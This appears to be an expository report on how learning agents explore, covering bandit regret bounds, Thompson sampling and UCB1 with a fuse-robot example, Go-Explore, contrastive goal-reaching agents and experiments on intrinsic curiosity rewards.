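All of these figures illustrate an asymptotic rate, which describes what happens as the number of pulls grows without limit, so they aren't guarantees for any particular number of pulls. For 100 pulls, the same formula gives 226 tries, which is impossible. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any rule and any fixed number of pulls there is a pair of levers on which the rule does almost as badly as guessing at random. The two results are compatible because Lai and Robbins hold the levers fixed and let the agent pull for as long as it takes to tell them apart, while Kulkarni and Lugosi fix the number of pulls first and then choose levers that defeat the rule within that number.

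The bound on how many times a rule must try the worse lever applies to any mechanism, whether a calculation, a coin toss or a drive.

### When an agent can do well without exploring

An agent that already knows the average reward from every lever has nothing to gain from exploring. Even partial knowledge can help a lot. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) considered an agent with two levers that knows the better lever's average reward and the difference Δ between the two averages, but not which lever is better. They gave a simple rule whose regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better lever, never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ. If Δ is 0.1, that limit is about 160 however long the agent continues, whereas without this knowledge an agent's regret must keep growing.

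Slivkins and colleagues identified what kind of knowledge is enough for the greedy rule to work. The rule can fail when there is what they call a decoy, a false account of the levers that the agent will never discover is false. In the first example, suppose the second lever really pays 0.9 but the agent believes it pays 0.2. The agent keeps pulling the first lever, expecting 0.6 and getting 0.6, so no result ever contradicts its mistake. Now suppose the agent knows that its two levers' average payments add up to 1.1. If it keeps pulling a lever that pays 0.5, it will learn that the other must pay 0.6, and it will switch.

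They proved that when the levers have a finite set of possible payments, the greedy agent's average loss per pull shrinks towards zero from any starting data if and only if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy, the agent has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck for ever. The result gives only limited support to the greedy rule, because problems without decoys are so easy that any reasonable rule succeeds, and in several standard kinds of bandit problem almost every case has a decoy.

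An agent may also do well without much exploring when it has little time. Clinical trials and product launches, for example, end on a date someone else has set. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) point out that a rule that keeps exploring loses some reward in every run, while a greedy rule loses heavily only in the runs where it settles on the wrong lever. With 20 pulls left, an agent that settles on a lever with a success rate of 0.5 instead of one with 0.6 loses only 2 successes on average. In their simulations, a greedy rule that starts each lever with some imaginary results, so that one early failure doesn't rule it out, matched or beat leading exploration algorithms.

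The third, more surprising exception comes from *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017), which studies agents that see some features of each new case before acting. A doctor, for example, sees a patient's test results before choosing a treatment. The greedy agent predicts how each treatment would work for this patient and chooses the one with the best prediction. It never gives a patient a treatment that looks worse in order to learn more about it. In medicine, giving such a treatment might be unethical.

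To see why this can work, suppose that one test result, x, ranges from −1 to 1, and that the benefit of each of two drugs is x times an unknown number specific to that drug. If the doctor thinks drug A has the larger number, she gives A to patients with a positive x and B to patients with a negative x. If she thinks B has the larger number, she does the reverse. Either way, because the patients vary, both drugs go to plenty of them, and she can correct her estimates from the results without deliberately exploring.

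The greedy rule works under a condition called covariate diversity. Roughly, whatever the agent currently believes, the cases in which each option looks best must still vary in every relevant way. Bastani and colleagues, who named the condition, proved that when it holds and there are two options, the greedy rule's regret grows in proportion to ln T, the best rate any rule can achieve on this kind of problem.

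The condition is easy to break. Suppose drug B also has an effect that is the same for every patient, and a few early failures have convinced the doctor that this effect is harmful. B may then look worse for everybody, in which case she will never give it again. The greedy rule can also fail when there are more than two options, though it still succeeds with some probability. Since an agent may not know in advance whether its cases are varied enough, Bastani and colleagues designed a rule that begins greedily, checks whether each option is getting enough varied data, and starts to explore only if one isn't. They also cite a later test by other researchers on 524 public datasets. The greedy rule beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of them, which suggests that real cases are often varied enough.

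These exceptions refute the claim that every competent agent must act in order to learn. The doctor in the example learns a great deal without giving up anything for it. The claim is true of agents that must cope with many possible environments over a long time, when their ordinary work won't expose their mistakes.

### When mistakes are permanent

An agent that pulls a bad lever loses a little reward and can carry on. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens when this assumption fails.

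An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it then is. These environments include ones where mistakes can't be undone. The standard is lenient in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a pit still meets it if it does as well as anything could from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that at least one design meets the standard when agents look only a limited distance ahead.

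Suppose such an agent keeps coming across a red button. It presses the button ten times, gets nothing and never presses it again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the eleventh press brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it stops after ten presses there too and falls short of the best possible reward for ever. This contradicts its guarantee, which was supposed to cover every environment. An agent that has the guarantee therefore can't stop after ten presses, or after any other number.

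Cohen and colleagues proved the general version of this argument. In every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must try, infinitely often, every course of action that a computer could specify. They assume that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward for ever, since an agent receiving such reward could safely stop exploring.

If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 presses and about 0.004% after 1,000. Since it never stops pressing, it is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it first loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that has lost this opportunity as incapacitated, because an agent free to act in the real world can normally find some way to come to harm. They proved nearly the same result for a weaker guarantee, under which the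 agent only has to approach the best possible reward on average over time.

The proof gives us a reason to doubt that competence requires this guarantee. It doesn't show that competent agents have to be reckless. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out, and nobody would call him incompetent for that.

An agent that weighs probabilities can sensibly stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that B already gives 1 at the start. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. On a scale where receiving 1 forever is worth 1, trying B once at the start is worth 0.5875 and sticking to A is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore.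 Suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up on B for good. If B starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent won't find out and will violate the guarantee, even though giving up was the best choice on its evidence.

Lai and Robbins also required a rule to do well on every problem in a class. Their class contained only levers, and meeting the requirement used up a few hundred pulls in 10,000. When the class contains every environment a computer could calculate, an agent that meets the requirement is destroyed or loses its freedom to act. How much an agent has to explore therefore depends on how many possibilities it must be ready for, and a competent agent can judge some of them too unlikely or too dangerous to test.

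Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent that leaves all exploring to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. The agent is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This is safe only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters.

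### Having knowledge without having explored

An agent with a mentor still needs information, but it doesn't have to take the risks of gathering it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to distinguish what a competent agent knows from how it came to know it.

Richens and colleagues studied agents that pursue goals made up of several steps. An agent counts as competent if, for every such goal up to a certain length, it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They proved that such an agent's choices contain a world model, here meaning an approximation of how likely each action is to lead to each result. Anyone who could see which action the agent chose for each goal could work out the model.

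The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. We could give a robot ten pushes and have it commit, with its first move, to making the door open either at most five times or more than five times. A competent robot commits to the likelier result. If we repeat this with other numbers in place of five, we can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the robot changes its choice.

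The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals. If P is the true probability, n is the greatest number of steps and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error is at most

*√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).*

For the door, with a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within 0.02 when it can handle 1,001. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues showed that even a perfect one doesn't need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

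The theorem doesn't show that a competent agent must have explored, because it holds regardless of how the agent was trained. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of randomly chosen actions and their results in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had chosen none of these actions themselves, but with longer records they could achieve longer goals, and their choices revealed a more accurate world model. Designers could also write a world model into an agent directly, or copy one from another agent that had explored.

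Knowledge from elsewhere is enough only while it stays accurate and covers what the agent needs. The theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues accept that where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts. A robot with a perfect record of last year's warehouse will still have to look for fuses that someone put away this morning, unless somebody tells it where they are.

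## How can an agent explore without being curious?

Suppose the fuse robot can look for a fuse in either of two cupboards, and each has a fixed but unknown chance of containing one on any given day. The robot has found a fuse on 6 of 10 visits to cupboard A and 1 of 2 visits to cupboard B. A has the better record, but two visits are too few to estimate B's chance well. Engineers have several rules for choosing where the robot should look next, and none requires it to want knowledge for its own sake.

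### Four rules for choosing a cupboard

A greedy robot compares A's average of 6/10 with B's 1/2 and goes to A. It keeps going to A unless A's average falls below 0.5, so it may never find out whether B is better.

The simplest remedy is to add some randomness. On 10% of days the robot tosses a coin to choose a cupboard, and on the other 90% it goes to the one with the better record. Half the coin tosses send it to A, so it visits B on 5% of days. This prevents the robot from getting stuck, but the coin toss doesn't depend on what the robot has already learned. Even if B had contained a fuse on only 1 of 1,000 visits, the robot would still go there on 5% of days.

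Random exploration wastes tries on options that are almost certainly not the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. The second has almost no chance of being the best, while the third might be, but random exploration tries both equally often.

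A rule called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", gives each option a bonus for being uncertain. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the formula as

*score = average so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n),*

where t is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. The robot has made 12 visits, and ln 12 is 2.485. The scores are therefore:

- for A, 0.6 + √(4.97 ÷ 10) = 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30
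- for B, 0.5 + √(4.97 ÷ 2) = 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08

The robot goes to B. The scores can be above 1, though a success rate can't, because they only have to rank the cupboards. The bonus is big enough that a cupboard's true success rate very rarely exceeds its score, so the robot treats each cupboard as about as good as it could plausibly be. If B is good, the robot benefits, and if it isn't, further visits reveal that and shrink the bonus. After three more empty visits, B's score is 1.24 and A's is 1.34, so the robot goes back to A. A cupboard's bonus grows slowly with ln t while the robot isn't visiting it, so the robot later returns to B.

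Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that simple rules can keep regret to logarithmic growth, and that the guarantee holds after any number of tries. Lai and Robbins had shown that regret cannot grow more slowly than this. But the guarantee for UCB1 is loose. With K options and a gap of Δ between the best two, Cesa-Bianchi gives the limit on regret after n tries as (8K/Δ) ln n + 5K. For two cupboards whose success rates differ by 0.1, the limit is about 1,480 fuses after 10,000 visits, more than the 1,000 a robot would lose by always choosing the worse cupboard. After a million visits the limit is about 2,220 fuses, while always choosing the worse cupboard would lose 100,000.

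Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses randomness more selectively. The robot begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after each visit it updates its beliefs about that cupboard. Those beliefs follow a beta distribution, a curve defined by two numbers, the successes plus one and the failures plus one. The numbers are 7 and 5 for A, and 2 and 2 for B. The robot then draws a success rate at random from each cupboard's distribution and goes to the cupboard with the higher draw.

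B's curve is much wider than A's, so B often gets a high draw. The chance that B's draw is below any number x is 3x² − 2x³. Under A's curve, the average of x² is 0.359 and that of x³ is 0.231. The chance that A's draw is higher is therefore 3 × 0.359 − 2 × 0.231 = 0.615, so the robot goes to B about 38% of the time. On the robot's evidence, this is also the probability that B is the better cupboard. In the example from Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling picks the option with 600 successes 82% of the time, the barely tested one 18% of the time and the one with 400 successes almost never. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites some evidence that people use a similar mechanism.

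| Rule | Chance of choosing B now | Chance after B is empty three more times |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Random exploration on 10% of days | 5% | 5% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 0%, until its bonus grows again |
| Thompson sampling | 38% | 9% |

None of these rules calculates the value of information, so they sometimes look curious. Suppose the warehouse closes tomorrow and the robot has one delivery left. Nothing it learns about B can help it later, so a robot that calculated the value of information would go to A. UCB1 still sends it to B, and Thompson sampling does so 38% of the time, because neither rule accounts for how many visits remain. An onlooker using the test of useless information might conclude that the robot has a drive to explore.

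The test gives the opposite result if the robot knows that A succeeds 60% of the time and that B succeeds either 10% or 30% of the time. A curious robot might visit B to find out which, but a robot using Thompson sampling never will, because any success rate it samples for B will be below A's 60%.

Thompson sampling can also miss useful information. Take the sealed box from the start of the report, which had a 60% chance of holding a fuse worth 10 points, while a trip to the storeroom was worth 7. A robot using Thompson sampling picks one possibility at random, according to these odds, and acts as if it were true. If it picks "fuse", it sends the box unopened, which is worth 6 points on average, and if it picks "empty", it goes to the storeroom. It never opens the box, because either way it acts as if it already knew what was inside. It scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4 on average, while a robot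 that opens the box first scores 8.8, minus any points deducted for looking. Thompson sampling therefore works well when the robot learns about an option by choosing it, but can fail when learning requires a separate action.

### Learning to explore from the task reward

In all these rules except the greedy one, the designer decides how the agent explores. Two groups showed in 2017 that networks with memory could instead learn to explore from the task reward alone. They did this through meta-learning, which means training an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that this requires three conditions: tasks that repeat, a memory of earlier attempts, and training that credits an action for rewards that come later.

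The researchers started with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and trained extra weights to predict the reward that would follow each action. The model is a transformer, a network that can use everything in a stretch of recent input, which here was a record of actions, observations and rewards. The agent took whichever action had the highest predicted reward, with no bonus for novelty or uncertainty.

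In one task, the agent chose between three levers with unknown success rates. In the other, Frozen Lake, it had to find a goal on a small grid while avoiding holes. Reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t, so a shorter route earned a larger reward. The agent kept the same set of levers or map for a random number of episodes, or attempts, before getting a new one.

In the results below, 0 is the average score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an agent that always makes the best choice.

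| Average episodes per task | Random exploration, levers | Thompson sampling, levers | Trained agent, levers | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With about 30 episodes per task, the trained agent beat Thompson sampling by more than the margins of error. Rentschler and Roberts expected this because the standard rules are designed for good results in the very long run and can be improved on over short periods. On Frozen Lake, they report a score of 0.670 in their table, while in the text they report the improvement over random action as 55.2% of the possible amount.

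On one Frozen Lake map, the agent also spent fewer of its steps in holes as it learned. Over ten trials, the share fell from about 9% in the first three episodes to 0.2% from the eighth episode on. It didn't always explore well, though. In some trials it never found the goal, or kept walking into walls. In others, it found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

When every task lasted a single episode, the agent's advantage disappeared. But in that case no rule could have beaten random choice on average, because the agent never got to use what it had learned.

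Shortening the memory had a similar effect. On the levers, the agent scored 0.704 with room for 1,024 tokens (small units of input), 0.792 with 256, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. On Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.120. An agent that can't remember its results will score badly however much it explores, so we can infer from these scores that the agent needed memory to succeed, but not how its exploration changed.

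Rentschler and Roberts also gave the agent experience from which it could learn that exploring is useful. They produced all its training data by choosing actions uniformly at random, so the data included many examples of trying an unfamiliar lever and getting a result. Before each test, they filled the agent's memory with more random actions. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can explore without an exploration reward, but much weaker evidence that it can explore without any designed exploration.

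### An agent that should have stopped exploring

Rentschler and Roberts then removed the third condition. In the main experiment, a reward in the next episode counted 0.9 times as much as one now. An agent can therefore learn that an uncertain lever is worth trying, since a good result will help it in later episodes. When they changed 0.9 to 0, the agent learned to predict only the reward from its next pull, so it should have had no reason to try a lever that looked worse.

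On the levers, the agent did about as well as before and still appeared to explore. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it was doing something close to Thompson sampling. A network normally predicts an average reward, but its predictions can also vary, seemingly at random, with the details of a long input. If they vary more when there is less evidence, choosing the highest prediction resembles choosing the highest random draw, as Thompson sampling does. To support this, Rentschler and Roberts started the agent many times on the same levers with different random records in its memory. Its first choices varied a lot, and its later ones became more consistent.

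I don't think this rules out the simpler explanation that the agent is purely greedy. An agent that knows nothing about three levers has no reason to prefer any of them, so tiny differences in its input could decide its first choice. A greedy agent's choices would still become more consistent as results came in. It can also look as if it is exploring. If it expects every lever to succeed half the time at first, one failure might lower its estimate for that lever to a third, and it would switch to an untried one. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with Thompson sampling and random exploration, but not with a purely greedy rule.

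On Frozen Lake, removing credit for later episodes reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408, though the agent still did much better than chance. Finding a better route there can take many steps with no immediate reward, so it makes sense that this credit would matter more.

### Returning to promising places

An agent can also explore by keeping good records. The best-known example is Go-Explore, a method for video games with rare rewards. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the method, and Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues extended it in *First return, then explore* (2020). They thought earlier methods failed because an agent could forget how to get back to a promising place, or because its own random actions could throw it off course on the way there.

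Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a situation from the archive.
2. Return to it without exploring, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Take random actions from there, up to 100 in the Atari games.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and replace the route to an old one if the new route is better.

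While it does this, the program uses the game score to decide which routes to keep, but it doesn't train on any reward. A second phase then uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a network that can play reliably. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must do a lot before scoring, the trained network averaged 43,791 points. The previous best under the same rules was 11,618, and the average human score was 4,753. On Pitfall, where no earlier method had scored under those rules, the network averaged 6,954.

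Some versions of the search program do favour unfamiliar places. On Montezuma's Revenge, one version was more likely to return to a place if the archive didn't yet contain the places on either side of it. This fills the functional role of curiosity, but it is a rule for choosing entries from a list, and the network that finally plays the game only has to score points.

Ecoffet and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves. A comparison agent with a reward for novelty found none in a billion frames of training, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. Go-Explore had the advantage of being able to jump back to a saved state, which a physical robot can't do. A version without this ability trained a network to retrace its best routes. It still scored 97,728 on Montezuma's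 Revenge, with help from a hand-built description of where the player was.

### Exploration on the way to a distant goal

Go-Explore still needs a program that chooses where to explore. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach removed that program too in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024). They gave an agent one observation of a difficult goal, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and had it try to reach that goal in every trial. The agent received no reward, not even for success, and no easier goals to practise on.

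The agent learns from its own attempts. Its network uses one list of numbers to represent an action and the situation in which the agent took it, and another to represent a later situation. Training makes an action's list similar to the lists of situations that followed it and different from those of unrelated situations, so researchers call the method contrastive. The similarity indicates how likely an action is to lead to a situation. The agent learns to choose actions whose lists are similar to the goal's, with a small incentive to keep its actions varied.

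The agent first reached the goal after an average of 3,197 trials when it had to put a lid on a box, 9,329 when it had to move a block between bins and 15,895 when it had to insert a peg. Random actions never succeeded on any of these tasks in 600,000 trials. Liu and colleagues had initially expected the method to work badly, because the agent's estimates of how to reach the goal are unreliable before it first gets there, and nothing in the method explicitly encourages exploration. The agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object and finally to pick it up. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less.

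Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a likely explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They proved that, under a simplifying assumption, the agent acts as though it received a reward at each step equal to the similarity between its internal representations of where it is and of its goal.

An agent starts in one of four connected rooms, and the goal is in the furthest. At first its representations of all the rooms are nearly the same, so every room resembles the goal. As the agent moves around the first room without finding the goal, training makes its representation of that room less similar to that of the goal. Other rooms now resemble the goal more than the first room does, so the agent moves on. When it finds the goal, training makes its representations of the places along its route more similar to that of the goal, and the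 agent starts to follow that route.

To check whether this required a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues built a simpler version that stored a short list of numbers for each situation. It solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, and showed the same pattern: the situations it visited most had become the least similar to the goal before it solved the puzzle, but they were the most similar afterwards. When they stored a separate similarity score for every pair of situations instead, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

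The explanation also accounts for an odd result from Liu and colleagues. When they gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal, got stuck and explored little of the maze. The unexplored parts would have given a curious agent a reason to continue. But an unreachable goal doesn't always stop exploration. The simpler agent of Bastankhah and colleagues went through all four rooms while pursuing an imaginary goal.

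A later version can handle much longer tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained agents to build towers of up to eight simulated cubes by choosing intermediate targets and adjusting how many they used as the tower grew. Two well-known methods that reward curiosity never completed an eight-cube tower in a billion steps. Results from other groups and from physical robots would help, because Benjamin Eysenbach co-wrote all three papers on contrastive agents, and Park and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation.

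### One strategy or several?

Many of these methods are arguably versions of one strategy. UCB1, Thompson sampling and the contrastive agent all favour options that could still turn out to be best, and choose them less often as evidence against them builds up. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) rewrites Thompson sampling as a greedy rule with a correction for remaining uncertainty, and shows that its structure resembles that of an optimal policy. Bastankhah and colleagues compare their agent with R-MAX, an older method that assumes every unfamiliar situation offers the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise.

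Despite these similarities, the methods are not interchangeable. Random exploration doesn't depend on uncertainty, and Thompson sampling never opens the fuse box. About all that every method has in common is that it sometimes tries things that don't currently look best.

Putting an agent in the same position many times might reveal which method it uses, though watching it learn once is unlikely to. Researchers could show the network that Rentschler and Roberts trained a record in which one lever succeeded 6 times in 10 and another succeeded once in 2, and vary the order of the results. If the network chose the less tested lever about 38% of the time, that would support their explanation. If it almost never did, it would probably be greedy. Researchers could also train an agent on tasks that always last 30 episodes. An agent that had learned the value of information should explore less as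 the end approached, whereas one that followed something like UCB1 or Thompson sampling would not adjust for the deadline.

Bastankhah and colleagues altered a contrastive agent's internal representations so that one patch of a room looked exactly like the goal. The agent visited that room much more, and it often made a detour to the patch even on trials where it went on to reach the real goal. An agent seeking new places would have stopped returning to the patch after a few visits.

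## When does a built-in reward for curiosity help?

Suppose a fuse is at the far end of the warehouse, eight steps from the fuse robot, and the robot has time to plan only three steps ahead. No three-step plan reaches the fuse, so every plan scores 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer any direction. Calculating the value of information doesn't help, because anything the robot learned in those three steps would be useful only after them. If its engineers add a small reward for going where it hasn't been lately, the plans no longer all score the same, and the robot works its way through the warehouse until the fuse is within three steps.

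The engineers want fuses and don't care where the robot has been, so the extra reward gives the robot a goal they don't share. The robot may still bring them more fuses with the extra reward than without it. Researchers have tested this idea by trying thousands of rewards on simple simulated agents and measuring what the agents achieved.

### Thirst, boxes and thousands of rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished reward from fitness. Fitness is the score that evolution or a designer would give an agent's whole life, while reward is the signal the agent learns from during that life. The best reward for a given agent and range of environments is the one that leads to the highest average fitness. They tested whether any other reward did better than the obvious candidate, a reward for exactly the events that add to fitness.

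The first agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms connected by gaps. In each life, one corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners varied between lives. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. Each reward assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

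| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A meal satisfied the agent for only one step, so it was hungry for nearly all its life (the top row), where being thirsty lowered its reward by 0.04. Fitness was highest with a thirst penalty of this size, and every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty for it. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they made drinking so attractive that it didn't eat enough.

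Given unlimited time, this agent could have learned to drink even if only food were rewarded, because its learning method gradually passes credit back from a meal to the steps that led to it. Its built-in dislike of thirst meant it didn't have to discover in every life that water matters, only where to find it.

The researchers' second experiment is closer to curiosity. The agent's grid contained two boxes. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat the food inside during that step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could increase its fitness.

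The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 per step, but by only 0.01 when a box was half-open. Opening an empty box therefore made the agent slightly better off, and it spent the first half of its life doing so. When food appeared, it immediately began eating at a nearly constant rate. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point.

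Singh and colleagues describe this as exploratory behaviour that psychologists would call intrinsically motivated. But they had decided beforehand that a reward could depend on whether the boxes were open, so the search could produce a liking for opening boxes but not a general liking for novelty. The liking for opening boxes also never wears off. It is more like the "manipulation drive" that Harlow's group attributed to monkeys than an interest in anything unfamiliar.

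### A drive in place of memory or foresight

A reward closer to curiosity did well in another experiment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lived among three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached the end of the right corridor. It planned with a model learned from experience, but the model represented the situation only by what the bird could currently observe, so the bird couldn't take into account which corridors it had just searched.

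When the researchers rewarded the bird only for eating, it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. Having found food in one place, it kept expecting food there and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61 worms. The best reward they found gave a little weight to eating (0.147) and much more (0.989) to a bonus for doing things the bird hadn't done recently. The bonus for an action was

*1 − 1/c,*

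where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that spot. It is 0.5 after 2 steps and 0.99 after 100. With this reward, the bird ate about 409 worms.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis ran the experiment for 200,000 steps and added a bird that kept track of the places it had checked since its last meal.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
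|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating and for what it hasn't done recently | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bonus greatly helped a bird with no memory of its search, but memory worked better. A bird that remembers which corridors are empty can rule them out, while the bonus only makes a bird tend to avoid places it has just been.

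In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it needed eight steps to get a meal. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best reward at each planning depth from 0 to 9 steps. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever the reward was. With eight or more steps, it did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. The bonus helped only at depths between 0 and 8, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

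Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward that differed from its designer's goal. Such an agent already does whatever serves that goal best, so a different reward can't improve its behavior. Singh and colleagues point out that Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar argument about people. Someone who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by caring only about that. Creatures without that understanding left more descendants when they evolved to want intermediate things such as food and sex.

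This evidence suggests that bounded learners can benefit from a drive, but not that they all need the same one. Which drive helps depends on what the agent lacks. Sorg and colleagues also tried a standard test in which an agent has to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The extra reward that helped there was based on the tip's height, which has nothing to do with curiosity.

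### Searching for a curiosity program

These searches covered rewards with only a few adjustable numbers. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched through whole programs. Like Barto, they suspected that evolution favoured curiosity because of what animals learn from it early in life.

In one set-up, a curiosity program uses everything that happens to an agent to compute a reward at each step. The agent learns only from this reward and never sees the task reward. An outer search then selects programs whose agents collect the most task reward over a whole lifetime. The agent acts greedily, but it explores because the reward it maximises changes as it gains experience.

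A program could have up to seven building blocks, such as neural networks, stores of recent observations and comparisons with the most similar past cases. This allowed tens of thousands of programs, and running them all in the most demanding environments would have taken decades of computing time. Alet and colleagues therefore dropped programs that failed in easy environments. They also predicted each program's performance from its building blocks. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the results, but this was enough to find most of the best programs after testing half of the total.

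As far as Alet and colleagues know, nobody had proposed the best two programs before. These programs matched or beat published curiosity methods at tasks as different as navigating a grid, landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling simulated walking robots. This is better evidence for a general reward for curiosity than the birds and boxes provide, because a liking for opening boxes would not help an agent land a spacecraft.

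The result doesn't show that a search without a bias toward curiosity would arrive at it. Every candidate was a program for computing a curiosity reward, and the search's designers had modelled the format on published methods. The comparison was also with other curiosity rewards, so it doesn't measure how much worse an agent would do with a different way of exploring, such as an archive of promising places.

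### Does an agent outgrow its curiosity?

Alet and colleagues let their programs use the agent's age when combining curiosity with the task reward, so a program could make curiosity fade over the agent's lifetime. Some people in online debates about brain-like AI argue that curiosity should fade in this way.

Their argument concerns a mind that learns from scratch. At first it acts more or less at random. It knows nothing about the world and can't judge what is worth investigating, so it needs a built-in reward that points it towards things it can learn from. Suppose that years later the same mind is trying to invent a better solar cell. By then it has learned that looking into surprises tends to help with inventions, so it can seek them out as a means to an end. Designers could then switch off the built-in reward without making the mind any worse at the job.

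They say the same about boredom. Someone who wanted only to make an AI as capable as possible would build in boredom for its "childhood" and then gradually reduce it to zero, because the AI would develop more flexible strategies that served the same purpose. They also doubt that curiosity would be enough by itself. A mind with no other drive might study the patterns of Rule 110 or the shapes of clouds forever and never turn to people or technology. Newborn babies seem to have something in the brainstem that draws their attention to faces and speech, and an AI might need something similar.

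Rewards for novelty and surprise helped agents make progress in Montezuma's Revenge where ordinary rewards did not, which is some evidence that curiosity is essential early on. But Go-Explore later did very well on the game by keeping an archive of states it had reached, and the contrastive agents of Liu and colleagues learned their tasks from scratch without a reward for curiosity. These agents still needed some way to try unfamiliar things, but it didn't have to be a drive. However, their tasks were much narrower than learning about the whole world, and somebody had shown Liu's agents what success looked like.

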